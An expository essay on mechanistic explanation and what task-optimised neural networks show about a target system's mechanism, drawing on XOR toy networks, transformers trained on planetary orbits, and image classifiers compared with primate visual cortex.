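# Mechanistic explanation and task-optimised neural networks: what a model that performs well shows about how a system works

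## What it takes to explain a system by its mechanism

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its internal parts and how they work together. Neuroscientists look for such explanations of brains, and some AI researchers look for similar explanations of the models they train. The system to be explained, whether a brain circuit, a person's choices or a trained AI model, is called the *target system*. Both groups often study a second system alongside the target, usually an artificial neural network that performs the same task or predicts what the target will do. Such a network can match the target closely and still work differently inside. Researchers disagree about how much the network's success reveals about the target, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they disagree about what should count as an explanation.

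An artificial neural network consists of simple calculating elements called units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the units before it by a *weight*, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the wanted one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. No one picks the individual weights or needs to know what any particular unit contributes when training ends.

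### Mechanisms and models of them

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and a finishing one. This is one of the definitions that later philosophy of science starts from. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. One of their examples is how a signal passes between two nerve cells. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which drift across to the second cell and bind to its receptors, and the binding changes that cell's voltage. Each stage brings about the next. An explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name the activity that leads from one stage to the next.

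Many definitions followed, but Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, finds a rough consensus in work that includes Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). On this view, a *mechanism* is an organised collection of parts and activities that produces, underlies or maintains some phenomenon, and a *mechanistic explanation* gives information about that mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), philosophers have mostly dropped the requirement that mechanisms work regularly, to allow for those that work only once or occasionally. A mechanism is still defined in relation to a particular phenomenon, which determines what belongs to it. For example, a nerve cell's sodium channels are part of the mechanism of its electrical pulse, but the DNA in the same cell is not.

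Craver's 2007 book proposed a two-way test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. An experimenter deliberately changes the part, which is called an *intervention*, and sees whether the behaviour of the whole changes. The experimenter then intervenes on the whole, by starting or stopping it, and sees whether the part's activity changes. A part inside the system that passes both tests counts as a component. This proposal has drawn a good deal of criticism. Some parts that plainly matter fail the test, and intervening on a whole unavoidably means intervening on its parts too, which makes the result hard to interpret causally. Many philosophers have concluded that the test doesn't define what a component is but does provide good evidence that a part is one, which may be enough for the working scientist.

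Being able to predict something is different from being able to explain it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, and the length of a flagpole's shadow, together with the angle of the sun, can be used to calculate the pole's height, but neither explains what it predicts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives these standard examples along with one about inner workings: the gas law only states that a gas expands when heated, so it cannot explain why. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) adds an example closer to neural networks. A machine built from Tinkertoys can play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but its blueprint does not explain how people play.

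*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) gives a two-part condition that separates explanatory models from descriptive ones. In a successful explanatory model, the variables must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the target mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those components. A model that meets neither part can still describe the target's inputs and outputs to any degree of accuracy. Mechanists call it a phenomenal model, meaning that it redescribes the phenomenon. The condition requires only that an explanation convey some information about the mechanism, so it allows abstract and idealised models, although readers have often taken it to require every detail.

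Craver's main case shows how this works on real equations. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre, in the giant axon of the squid. Its central equation adds up the currents that cross the cell's membrane:

I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + G_l (V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. The next two are the potassium and sodium currents, and the last is a small leak of other ions. V is the voltage measured from its resting value, and V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which each current would stop. Each G is the membrane's maximum conductance, or how easily it can let that kind of ion through. The potassium and sodium currents are scaled by n, m and h, which change with voltage and time. Hodgkin and Huxley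 derived the pulse's shape, height, threshold and speed from this equation, along with the short period after the pulse when the cell is harder to excite.

In 1952, only some of these terms mapped onto parts of the squid's axon. Sodium and potassium ions do cross the membrane, but Hodgkin and Huxley chose the equations for n, m and h, and the powers to which they raised them, because the resulting curves fitted their data. They pictured particles moving within the membrane to let ions through, but warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this picture. They thought that equations "of very different form" would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well. Hodgkin later recalled that electrical measurements could reveal only very general information about the kind of system at work.

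They had run into *degeneracy*, which means that many different internal arrangements can produce the same performance or fit the same data. In Craver's terms, the moving particles were a how-possibly model, a conjecture about parts that would produce the pulse if they existed. A how-actually model required different evidence. In the 1960s, Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others proposed that ions pass through protein pores with gates. Senior scientists were so suspicious of the idea that at meetings they asked anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word carried no mechanistic implications. Researchers have since isolated the channels, worked out their sequences, recorded from single ones and blocked them with drugs. People are persuaded that the channels are real because these independent methods agree and because researchers can use channels to change other things in the cell.

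Craver concludes that the equations alone do not explain the action potential, though he allows that they explain a good deal when combined with what is known about membranes and channels. He also concedes that parts of the equations for n, m and h happen to correspond roughly to features of real channels. The case seems to favour asking of each term, rather than of the whole model, whether it maps onto the mechanism, since an equation's sodium current can describe part of the mechanism even if the factor that multiplies it was chosen to fit the data.

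Craver argues that knowing the mechanism is useful in practice even when a model already predicts well, because it lets someone answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. For example, someone who knows about sodium channels can explain that the poison tetrodotoxin abolishes the action potential by blocking them. A model that summarises only the normal action potential does not show where its predictions will stop holding.

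### Two ways to build a model

Many modellers train a network to do a task, such as recognising objects or finding its way through a maze, and then compare it with an animal that does the same task. The internal settings of such a *task-optimised network* come from training it to do the task well, not from measurements of the target. According to Crook and Kästner's *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, researchers choose the number of layers, the number and kind of units, the pattern of connections and the learning rule. Training determines the rest, including which units do which job.

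Other modellers begin with *component-level data*, which are measurements of the target's individual parts and connections, such as its cell types, its wiring, recordings of its neurons or, for an AI model, its weights. A *connectome*, for example, is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. A *connectome-constrained network* is a model that allows only the connections on such a map. The map doesn't supply every number the network needs, so the modeller has to assume the missing ones or find them by training the network on a task.

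Many models therefore combine anatomical data with training. A network with trained weights may copy its broad layout from anatomy, and a network built from a connectome may have its remaining parameters set by training. It helps to ask which of a model's features were measured, which were assumed and which training produced, because agreement with the target means something different in each case. If a modeller copied the wiring from an animal, the match between the two is not evidence for the model. If training alone produced a response that also appears in the animal, the match is a finding, but degeneracy limits what it shows about the animal's mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same response.

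A successfully trained network can do the task, but nothing in the training makes its units correspond to parts of the system being modelled. A network built from measurements has parts that correspond to real ones, but it may fail to do anything the animal does, because one wrong guess about an unmeasured value can stop it from working.

Critics of task-optimised networks in neuroscience often say that these networks replace one black box with another. Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021) gives an example from hearing. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether neurons in some auditory region process a sound's timing and frequencies separately or jointly. The traditional method is to write one model for each hypothesis and see which predicts the neurons best. Now suppose the researcher trains a network to classify natural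 sounds, and its units predict the neurons better than any of the handwritten models. The critic will object that nobody knows what those units represent, so the question about timing and frequency remains unanswered and there are now two systems to understand. Thompson observes that the network is, in one sense, perfectly transparent, since anyone can read every weight and every unit's activity. People still feel that something is missing, which shows that they want more than access to the numbers.

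The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta makes the stronger claim that models in computational neuroscience face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and the power to confer understanding. She compares two methods of inferring arm movements from activity in the motor cortex. An algorithm from 1986 is simple and works surprisingly well, though it rests on assumptions known to be false. A recurrent network from 2012 is accurate but opaque, and writing out its equations would hardly help because they contain so many non-linear terms. Crook and Kästner dispute Chirimuuta's claim, though they grant that individual models may get harder to understand as they predict better. They reply that scientists want to understand the phenomenon, and that a difficult model can contribute to this once people have analysed it and combined the results with other evidence. This seems right, but analysing a trained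 network reveals the network's mechanism without establishing that the brain has the same one, as an example with two very small networks shows.

### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a rule for two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The answer is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two networks that compute it, each with two hidden units:

Network A: ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

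Network B: ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Network A counts how many inputs are on. Its first hidden unit adds the inputs, and its second stays at zero unless both are on. When both are on, the first unit gives 2 and the second gives 1. The output is the first minus twice the second, which is 0. Network B compares the two inputs. Its first hidden unit is active when x1 is larger and its second when x2 is larger, and the output is the size of the difference between the inputs. When both inputs are on, they are equal, so neither hidden unit is active and the output is again 0.

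| Input (x1, x2) | Exclusive-or | A | B | A without its second unit | B without its second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | undefined | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both networks are right on all four inputs for which the rule has an answer. Suppose that A is the target system and a scientist proposes B as a model of it. B predicts A's answers perfectly, but it fails Kaplan and Craver's condition because its first variable stands for "x1 is larger than x2" and nothing in A corresponds to that. Each of A's hidden units responds identically to (0, 1) and (1, 0), so relabelling or combining them cannot produce a quantity that distinguishes the two inputs, whereas each of B's hidden units distinguishes them.

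Silencing a hidden unit, which means fixing its output at zero, reveals the difference between A and B. With the second unit silenced, A goes wrong only on (1, 1), where it now gives 2, while B goes wrong only on (0, 1), where it gives 0. The numbering of the units is arbitrary, so the first ones should be checked too. With the first unit silenced, A gives 0 on both (0, 1) and (1, 0) and −2 on (1, 1), while B fails only on (1, 0). Silencing either unit in B never produces an error on (1, 1), so a scientist who saw that error in the target after silencing one unit could rule out B without knowing which unit it was.

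New inputs can also distinguish A from B without anyone examining their internal workings. Given (2, 0), A returns 0 and B returns 2. Given (0.5, 0.5), A returns 1 and B returns 0. Craver makes a similar point about nerve cells, where two possible mechanisms can account equally well for normal action potentials but behave differently under conditions that no healthy animal would meet, which is why physiologists learn so much from biologically bizarre preparations. The new inputs must be ones for which A and B give different outputs, so repeating the original four would never distinguish them.

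Passing such a test does not single out one mechanism either. A third network, C, has three hidden units and computes ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). It agrees with A on every input that contains no negative number, including (2, 0), and silencing its last unit causes the same error on (1, 1) as silencing A's second unit. A scientist who ran only those two tests would rule out B but could not tell A from C. Silencing one of the other units would distinguish them, and so would the input (−1, 2), on which A gives 1 and C gives 2. Experiments rule out alternative mechanisms that somebody has thought of, so confidence in the one that remains depends on how well people have searched for others.

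Some differences escape both kinds of test. Halving the weights and the constant going into one of A's hidden units, and doubling the weight coming out, leaves the network's behaviour the same on every possible input and after every silencing. Only a recording of the unit's own activity would show the change. Few people would call the result a different mechanism, since the parts, their functions and their organisation are the same. But "the same mechanism" has no definite meaning until someone decides how detailed the correspondence must be. Exclusive-or is also a very easy task, and Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have argued that far fewer mechanisms can perform harder tasks, at least at a suitable level of abstraction. However, researchers who listed every circuit that could account for the behaviour of a tiny network found a great many.

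### Whether good explanations must be mechanistic

Some philosophers deny that good explanations in this area have to describe mechanisms. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that cognitive models, which describe mental processes, relate to the underlying system quite differently from mechanistic models and can explain without being mechanistic. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, discusses calculations that recur in nervous systems, such as normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of a pool of neurons. Different biological machinery can carry out the same calculation, so examining the machinery in any one place explains little about why the calculation is so widespread. Chirimuuta argues that a better explanation is that the calculation encodes information efficiently,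 much as biologists explain a trait by what it is good for.

Mechanists have mostly replied that the critics are attacking an exaggerated version of their view. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, holds that computational models explain to the extent that they describe mechanisms, so an abstract model can explain something while leaving out most of the biology. A mechanist can add that the normalisation model does describe a causal arrangement, in which the activity of the pool suppresses the response of each neuron. This reply answers the charge of obsession with detail better than it answers the question of why brains normalise in the first place. Mechanists have not always claimed to answer questions of that kind, and Machamer and colleagues said outright that they did not think all explanations describe mechanisms. Brun, in *How do Computational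 Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, compares several accounts of computational explanation and finds that many, but not all, can meet the criteria for causal explanation. Even if Chirimuuta is right, an account of why a system should compute exclusive-or would apply equally to network A and network B, so anyone who wanted to know which of them a particular brain contained would still have to examine that brain.

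## A transformer trained to predict planetary orbits

Planetary motion is a convenient first case because its mechanism is known. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicted the planets' positions very precisely but did not explain why the orbits were ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived them from a force between the sun and the planet, and the same force explained many things besides orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's force as well as Kepler's geometry.

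Their network was a transformer, the type used in most language models. It predicts the next item in a sequence by combining information from the items before it. They treat the network as a small example of a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. Neuroscientists now build models of the brain in this way.

### Training on simulated orbits

For training data, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses. They drew the orbits' shapes from a distribution fitted to known exoplanets. Planets are so much lighter than stars that the simulation ignored their pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict all the data.

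The researchers represented each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded weekly for half of the systems and every six months for the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each bin was about two million kilometres wide. The network, which had 109 million weights, predicted a position by choosing one bin for x and one for y.

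On solar systems outside its training data, the transformer's R² was above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet would stay where it was when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive-bias probe

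Many rules will fit any small set of examples, so every learning system favours some rules over others when it extrapolates. Vafa and colleagues call the functions that a system tends to learn from limited data its *inductive bias*. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a group of bodies consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine what happens next. If a network has absorbed Newtonian mechanics and is given a few examples of a new quantity that depends on the state, its guesses about other cases should depend on the state too.

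To test this, the researchers made 100 small datasets, each of which paired 100 points on orbits with a simple function of the state. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means that they trained it further on those examples. Write m_D(x) for the prediction that the copy trained on dataset D makes for input x. For pairs of new inputs, they calculated

I(x, x′) = −average over D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

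This quantity is close to zero when the copies consistently treat the two inputs alike, and strongly negative when they don't. The researchers also calculated it for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly. If the network extrapolated from the state, its values would match the oracle's, but they matched badly. The copies made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

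Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system, giving it 1% of the true values, or at most about ten points per planet. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as F = G·m1·m2/r², where m1 and m2 are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network predicted the force at the remaining points poorly, but an oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

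They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. To see what law the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of mathematical operations for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

| | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
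|---|---|
| Newton's law | m1·m2 / r² |
| Sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m2) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law for every sample, so the search works. They conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That reads a little too much into the formulas, because one fine-tuned network made all the predictions and the samples came from a single test set, so there was only one function to find. Getting five unrelated formulas suggests that none of them describes that function well. The predictions clearly don't follow Newton's law, but the formulas are probably not laws that the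 network learned either.

The network may also have lacked the information it needed. A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so nobody could infer the mass from the positions, whereas the oracle received it directly. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and the masses do affect the motion. For that network, the search returned m1/exp(r), which correctly decreases with distance but is still the wrong formula.

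If the network doesn't use Newton's state, the same researchers' work on the board game Othello offers a clue to what it uses instead. They took a network trained to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting moves and lost some of the others. After further training, though, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves could identify which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same network trained from scratch.

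### Ellipses or forces

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said of the orbit result that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go." How broadly this applies depends on how much of the failure came from this particular set-up.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, put part of the blame on the bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start, so training has to discover that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's group had released and tried to recover each bin's position from a weighted sum of its numbers. The best R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. In small experiments on sine waves, they found that the quality of this map depended on the number of bins, V, and the number of training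 tokens (recorded positions), D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues call a poor map a deal breaker, since a network can't compute the force without distances. This is probably too strong, because the network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have recovered the geometry somehow.

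Liu and colleagues instead dropped the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's group had tried this, but it worked less well. Small errors accumulate when the network uses its own predictions as input, and Liu and colleagues saw predicted planets fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, and with the right amount of noise the new version outperformed the binned one at every dataset size they tried.

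The result was still not Newtonian. Liu and colleagues examined what the network had learned using *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity fitted to predict some quantity. When the network was given the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. When it was given only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. As the input shortened, the network changed steadily from the first pattern to the second.

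A standard approximation shows why two positions should have this effect. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, and Δt is a short step, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM·r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

where M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last is the acceleration due to gravity, which bends the path. A network that sees two positions can get the straight line by simple arithmetic, and computing the force is the most direct way to get the rest. With 100 positions it can fit a curve to the past and continue it.

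This fix depends on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' data, where GM equals 1 for every orbit. In the original data, the stars' masses varied tenfold, and a planet with a given position and velocity follows a different path around a heavy star than around a light one. Two positions would not be enough to predict the next one there, so the network would need a longer history, or the star's mass, to apply Newton's law.

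The networks with longer histories predicted orbits more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. A developer who picked the best predictor would therefore have picked Kepler's method, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that better prediction will lead to the right mechanism. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that this is not a defect, since people can predict the path of a thrown ball without solving Newton's equations. On this view, many internal models do equally well when there is only one task. Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where fitting ellipses fails. That seems the more interesting experiment, because it would favour a method based on forces without restricting the network's input.

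In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the long history and the 7,000 bins and added physics in other ways. In one version, they also trained the network to report the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The mean squared error over 128 future steps fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², even though they didn't use this extra output when generating orbits. The 1.08 figure averages three training runs that differed enormously, but the version with angular momentum also did better in all five comparisons in a later set of runs. In another version, the network predicted positions relative to the star, which gave an error of 0.20 AU². Adding a component that works with the distances and relative motions between bodies reduced the error to 0.06 AU².

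Christou and colleagues then repeated the force test, with 25 labelled points for each of 16 orbits. They scored each version by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain network scored 0.337. The best version scored 0.544, about what it would score if every predicted direction were 57 degrees off. These figures come from a single training run. The version that predicted forces best used relative coordinates and an extra training term that linked the network's representations of the same planet at successive moments, but a different version predicted orbits best.

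Liu and colleagues trained their two-position network only to predict, and it represented the force, so the first result does not show that training on prediction can never produce such a network. The first result does show that excellent predictions are weak evidence that a network has found the force. Both follow-ups support this, because in each one the network that predicted orbits best was not the one that did best on forces.

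### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad result afterwards might reflect damage from the fine-tuning itself. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *The Observer Effect in World Models* by repeating the orbit experiment. They fitted a linear probe for the force to the network's activity, leaving its weights unchanged. On 50 sets of orbits generated under conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's processing of the positions.

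They also found signs of what had gone wrong in the units that fine-tuning changed most, where information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star had weakened while information about mass survived. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of exactly 1. That may well explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system, which has only one star. It is a less convincing explanation for the strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning the model on systems with a wide range of star masses before searching for those formulas.

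Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to predict simulated supernovae but did so badly. A probe of the unchanged network recovered almost nothing about the gas's internal energy, with a correlation of 0.21. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, evidently because the network learned about internal energy during the test.

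The probe's typical error on the force was still about 25%, and its score is somewhat optimistic because Internò and colleagues chose which layer to read by comparing layers on the same 50 test sets. When they ran symbolic regression on the probe's output, they got 1/r² plus a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses. A correlation of 0.91 also corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. Liu and colleagues got about 0.9 for the force from a network that they believe was fitting ellipses. The comparison is rough because the data and networks differ, but a score of this size doesn't show whether a network is using Newton's method or Kepler's.

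Vafa and colleagues anticipated part of this dispute. They chose fine-tuning because a probe may find several quantities in a network's activity without revealing which of them the network uses. That complaint about probes is fair, but fine-tuning doesn't reliably show this either. It measures how readily a network adapts to a new task, which matters for scientific use, but a network might compute forces to predict orbits and still adapt badly. To test for the causal match that Kaplan and Craver ask for, a researcher could alter the activity that represents the force and check whether the predicted orbit changes as Newton's law requires. In a network that fits ellipses, altering the activity that represents the ellipse should have the larger effect. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report such an intervention.

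## Image-recognition networks as models of the visual cortex

Vision has no equation comparable to Newton's law for orbits, so most researchers who use networks as models of the visual cortex judge them by how well they predict the responses of neurons. They concentrate on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. It begins at area V1, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, and continues through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to more complex things such as faces. The typical network learns to name the main object in a photograph, often from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

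### How to score a network against neurons

An experimenter shows images to a monkey while electrodes record from its brain. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used a standard set of 2,560 images with recordings from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT. The modeller runs the same images through the network, notes the activity of every unit in one layer, and tries to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of those units. If z(x) is the list of the units' activities for image x, the predicted response is

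ŷ(x) = w · z(x) + b

where w contains one weight per unit and b is a constant. A layer usually has more units than there are images, so many different sets of weights would fit the recordings exactly, and most of them would predict new images badly. Modellers therefore penalise large weights. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, use ridge regression, which chooses the w and b that minimise

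Σ [y(x) − ŷ(x)]² + α‖w‖²

Here y(x) is the recorded response, the sum runs over the images reserved for fitting, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The test uses images that played no part in the fitting. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted on 90% of the images, tested on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times. A neuron's score is

r(ŷ, y) / c

where r is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses to the test images. The noise ceiling, c, is the highest correlation that any model could be expected to reach, given that the neuron responds a little differently each time the monkey sees the same image. If the correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8, the score is 0.75. This is the network's *linear predictivity* for that neuron. Modellers take the mean or median over neurons and usually report whichever layer does best. In *Inconsistencies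 between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, for example, a layer in the middle of the network fitted V4 best, with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.95, and a later one fitted IT best, with 0.88. Research groups select, correct and average in different ways, so a score from one pipeline can't be compared with a score from another.

A high score doesn't require any unit to behave like any neuron. In the exclusive-or example from earlier, network A has two hidden units, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Network C has three: ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Suppose that A is the brain and C is the model. As long as no input is negative, the sum of C's first two units equals A's first unit, and C's third unit equals A's second. C therefore gets a perfect score, even though it has a separate unit for each input and A does not. If A is instead the model and C the brain,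 A's units, fitted to the four inputs of the exclusive-or rule, predict each of C's first two with a correlation of only 0.71. Linear predictivity can therefore detect some wrong models, but it can also give a perfect score to a model with parts the brain lacks.

The test images are another weakness. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out that test images usually come from the same domain as the images used for fitting, such as photographs of natural objects. A good score on them does not show how well the network would predict responses to images from other domains.

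### Recognition accuracy and neural fit

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained for tasks such as object recognition responded to images much like neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. The networks fitted these neurons considerably better than the hand-tuned models of the time. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to fit the neurons better.

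Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned the comparison into a public benchmark, Brain-Score, in 2018. Anyone can submit a model, and the site scores it on private data from dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. Schrimpf's group found an overall correlation of 0.92 between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its fit to IT, but noted that the link was weaker among the best networks. Many people concluded from results like this that the demands of recognising objects had shaped IT, and that engineers who built better classifiers would produce better models of the brain as a by-product.

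Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the match is impressive even though the fit can weight the network's units freely. The responses of IT neurons and of units deep in a network are both highly non-linear functions of the image, and weighted sums of one set of such functions would almost never match an unrelated set. They add that early layers tend to fit early brain areas best and late layers fit late areas best, which would be hard to explain if the match came merely from having many units to choose from. They attribute the agreement to hard tasks having few solutions.

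Training on the task explains only part of the match between these networks and the visual cortex, however. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that untrained networks often predict neurons' responses well above chance. Gokce and Schrimpf found high neural alignment at the start of training in ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of convolutional network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and this design alone seems to make it somewhat similar to the visual cortex. An untrained network can't recognise anything, so the alignment it shows is not evidence about whether the brain and the network have the same purpose.

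### Better classifiers stop fitting better

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, checked whether the link between accuracy and neural fit still held for newer networks. They compared 104 networks on three IT datasets from the Brain-Score site and found that fit was falling as ImageNet accuracy rose. They then scored 135 networks on recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey had seen only 14 images, but at many different positions, which let the experimenters map how strongly the neurons responded to each part of an image. Higher accuracy again went with worse fit. A small network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a much larger one with 84.9%.

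In the 2025 follow-up, the turning point on Brain-Score came at about 70% accuracy, where the best networks explained around half of the variance in IT. Linsley, Feng and Serre also scored several hundred networks from a public library covering a decade of computer vision. Of these, 111 matched human accuracy on a corrected version of ImageNet, and four exceeded it. One of the four, EVA-02 (2023), fitted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data correlated with better fit. Among the more accurate ones, none of the factors the researchers examined, including size, depth, type of architecture and training data, correlated with better fit.

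Public networks differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what causes a trend. Gokce and Schrimpf got round this by training more than 600 networks themselves and varying the size of the network and the amount of data separately. They fitted curves to the results, with compute C̃ measured in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations:

Neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 · C̃^−0.16

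Behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 · C̃^−0.06

Behavioural alignment measures how closely a network's pattern of confusions between objects resembles a primate's. By Gokce and Schrimpf's formulas, a network trained with 10¹⁹ operations scores about 0.42 for neural alignment and 0.39 for behavioural alignment. A hundred times more compute raises the scores to 0.45 and 0.54. Behavioural alignment keeps improving towards a perfect score, while neural alignment has almost reached its limit of 0.48. More training images helped more than a larger network did, and Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best use of extra compute is to increase the data roughly as C^0.7 and the network size as C^0.3, where C is total compute. Changing the training method didn't remove the limit, and networks that learned from unlabelled images levelled off too.

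It is less clear whether the neural fit falls or only stops rising. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) averaged over eight datasets and found that more accurate networks still fitted slightly better, with shrinking gains at the top. Linsley's trend lines follow the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy rather than the average network. The two-monkey recordings came from patches of IT that respond strongly to faces, a category ImageNet lacks. Results from several groups and many datasets support the plateau, but the decline may depend on the recordings and how the modeller fits them.

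The two groups also seem to disagree about behaviour. Linsley and colleagues used an online game called ClickMe to map the parts of an image that people consider important for recognising the object, and compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement rose with accuracy at first and then dropped sharply, as the most accurate networks came to rely on features such as backgrounds and textures. Gokce and Schrimpf's networks, however, made increasingly human-like mistakes as they grew. Both findings can be true if the newer networks give more primate-like answers without reaching them in a more primate-like way.

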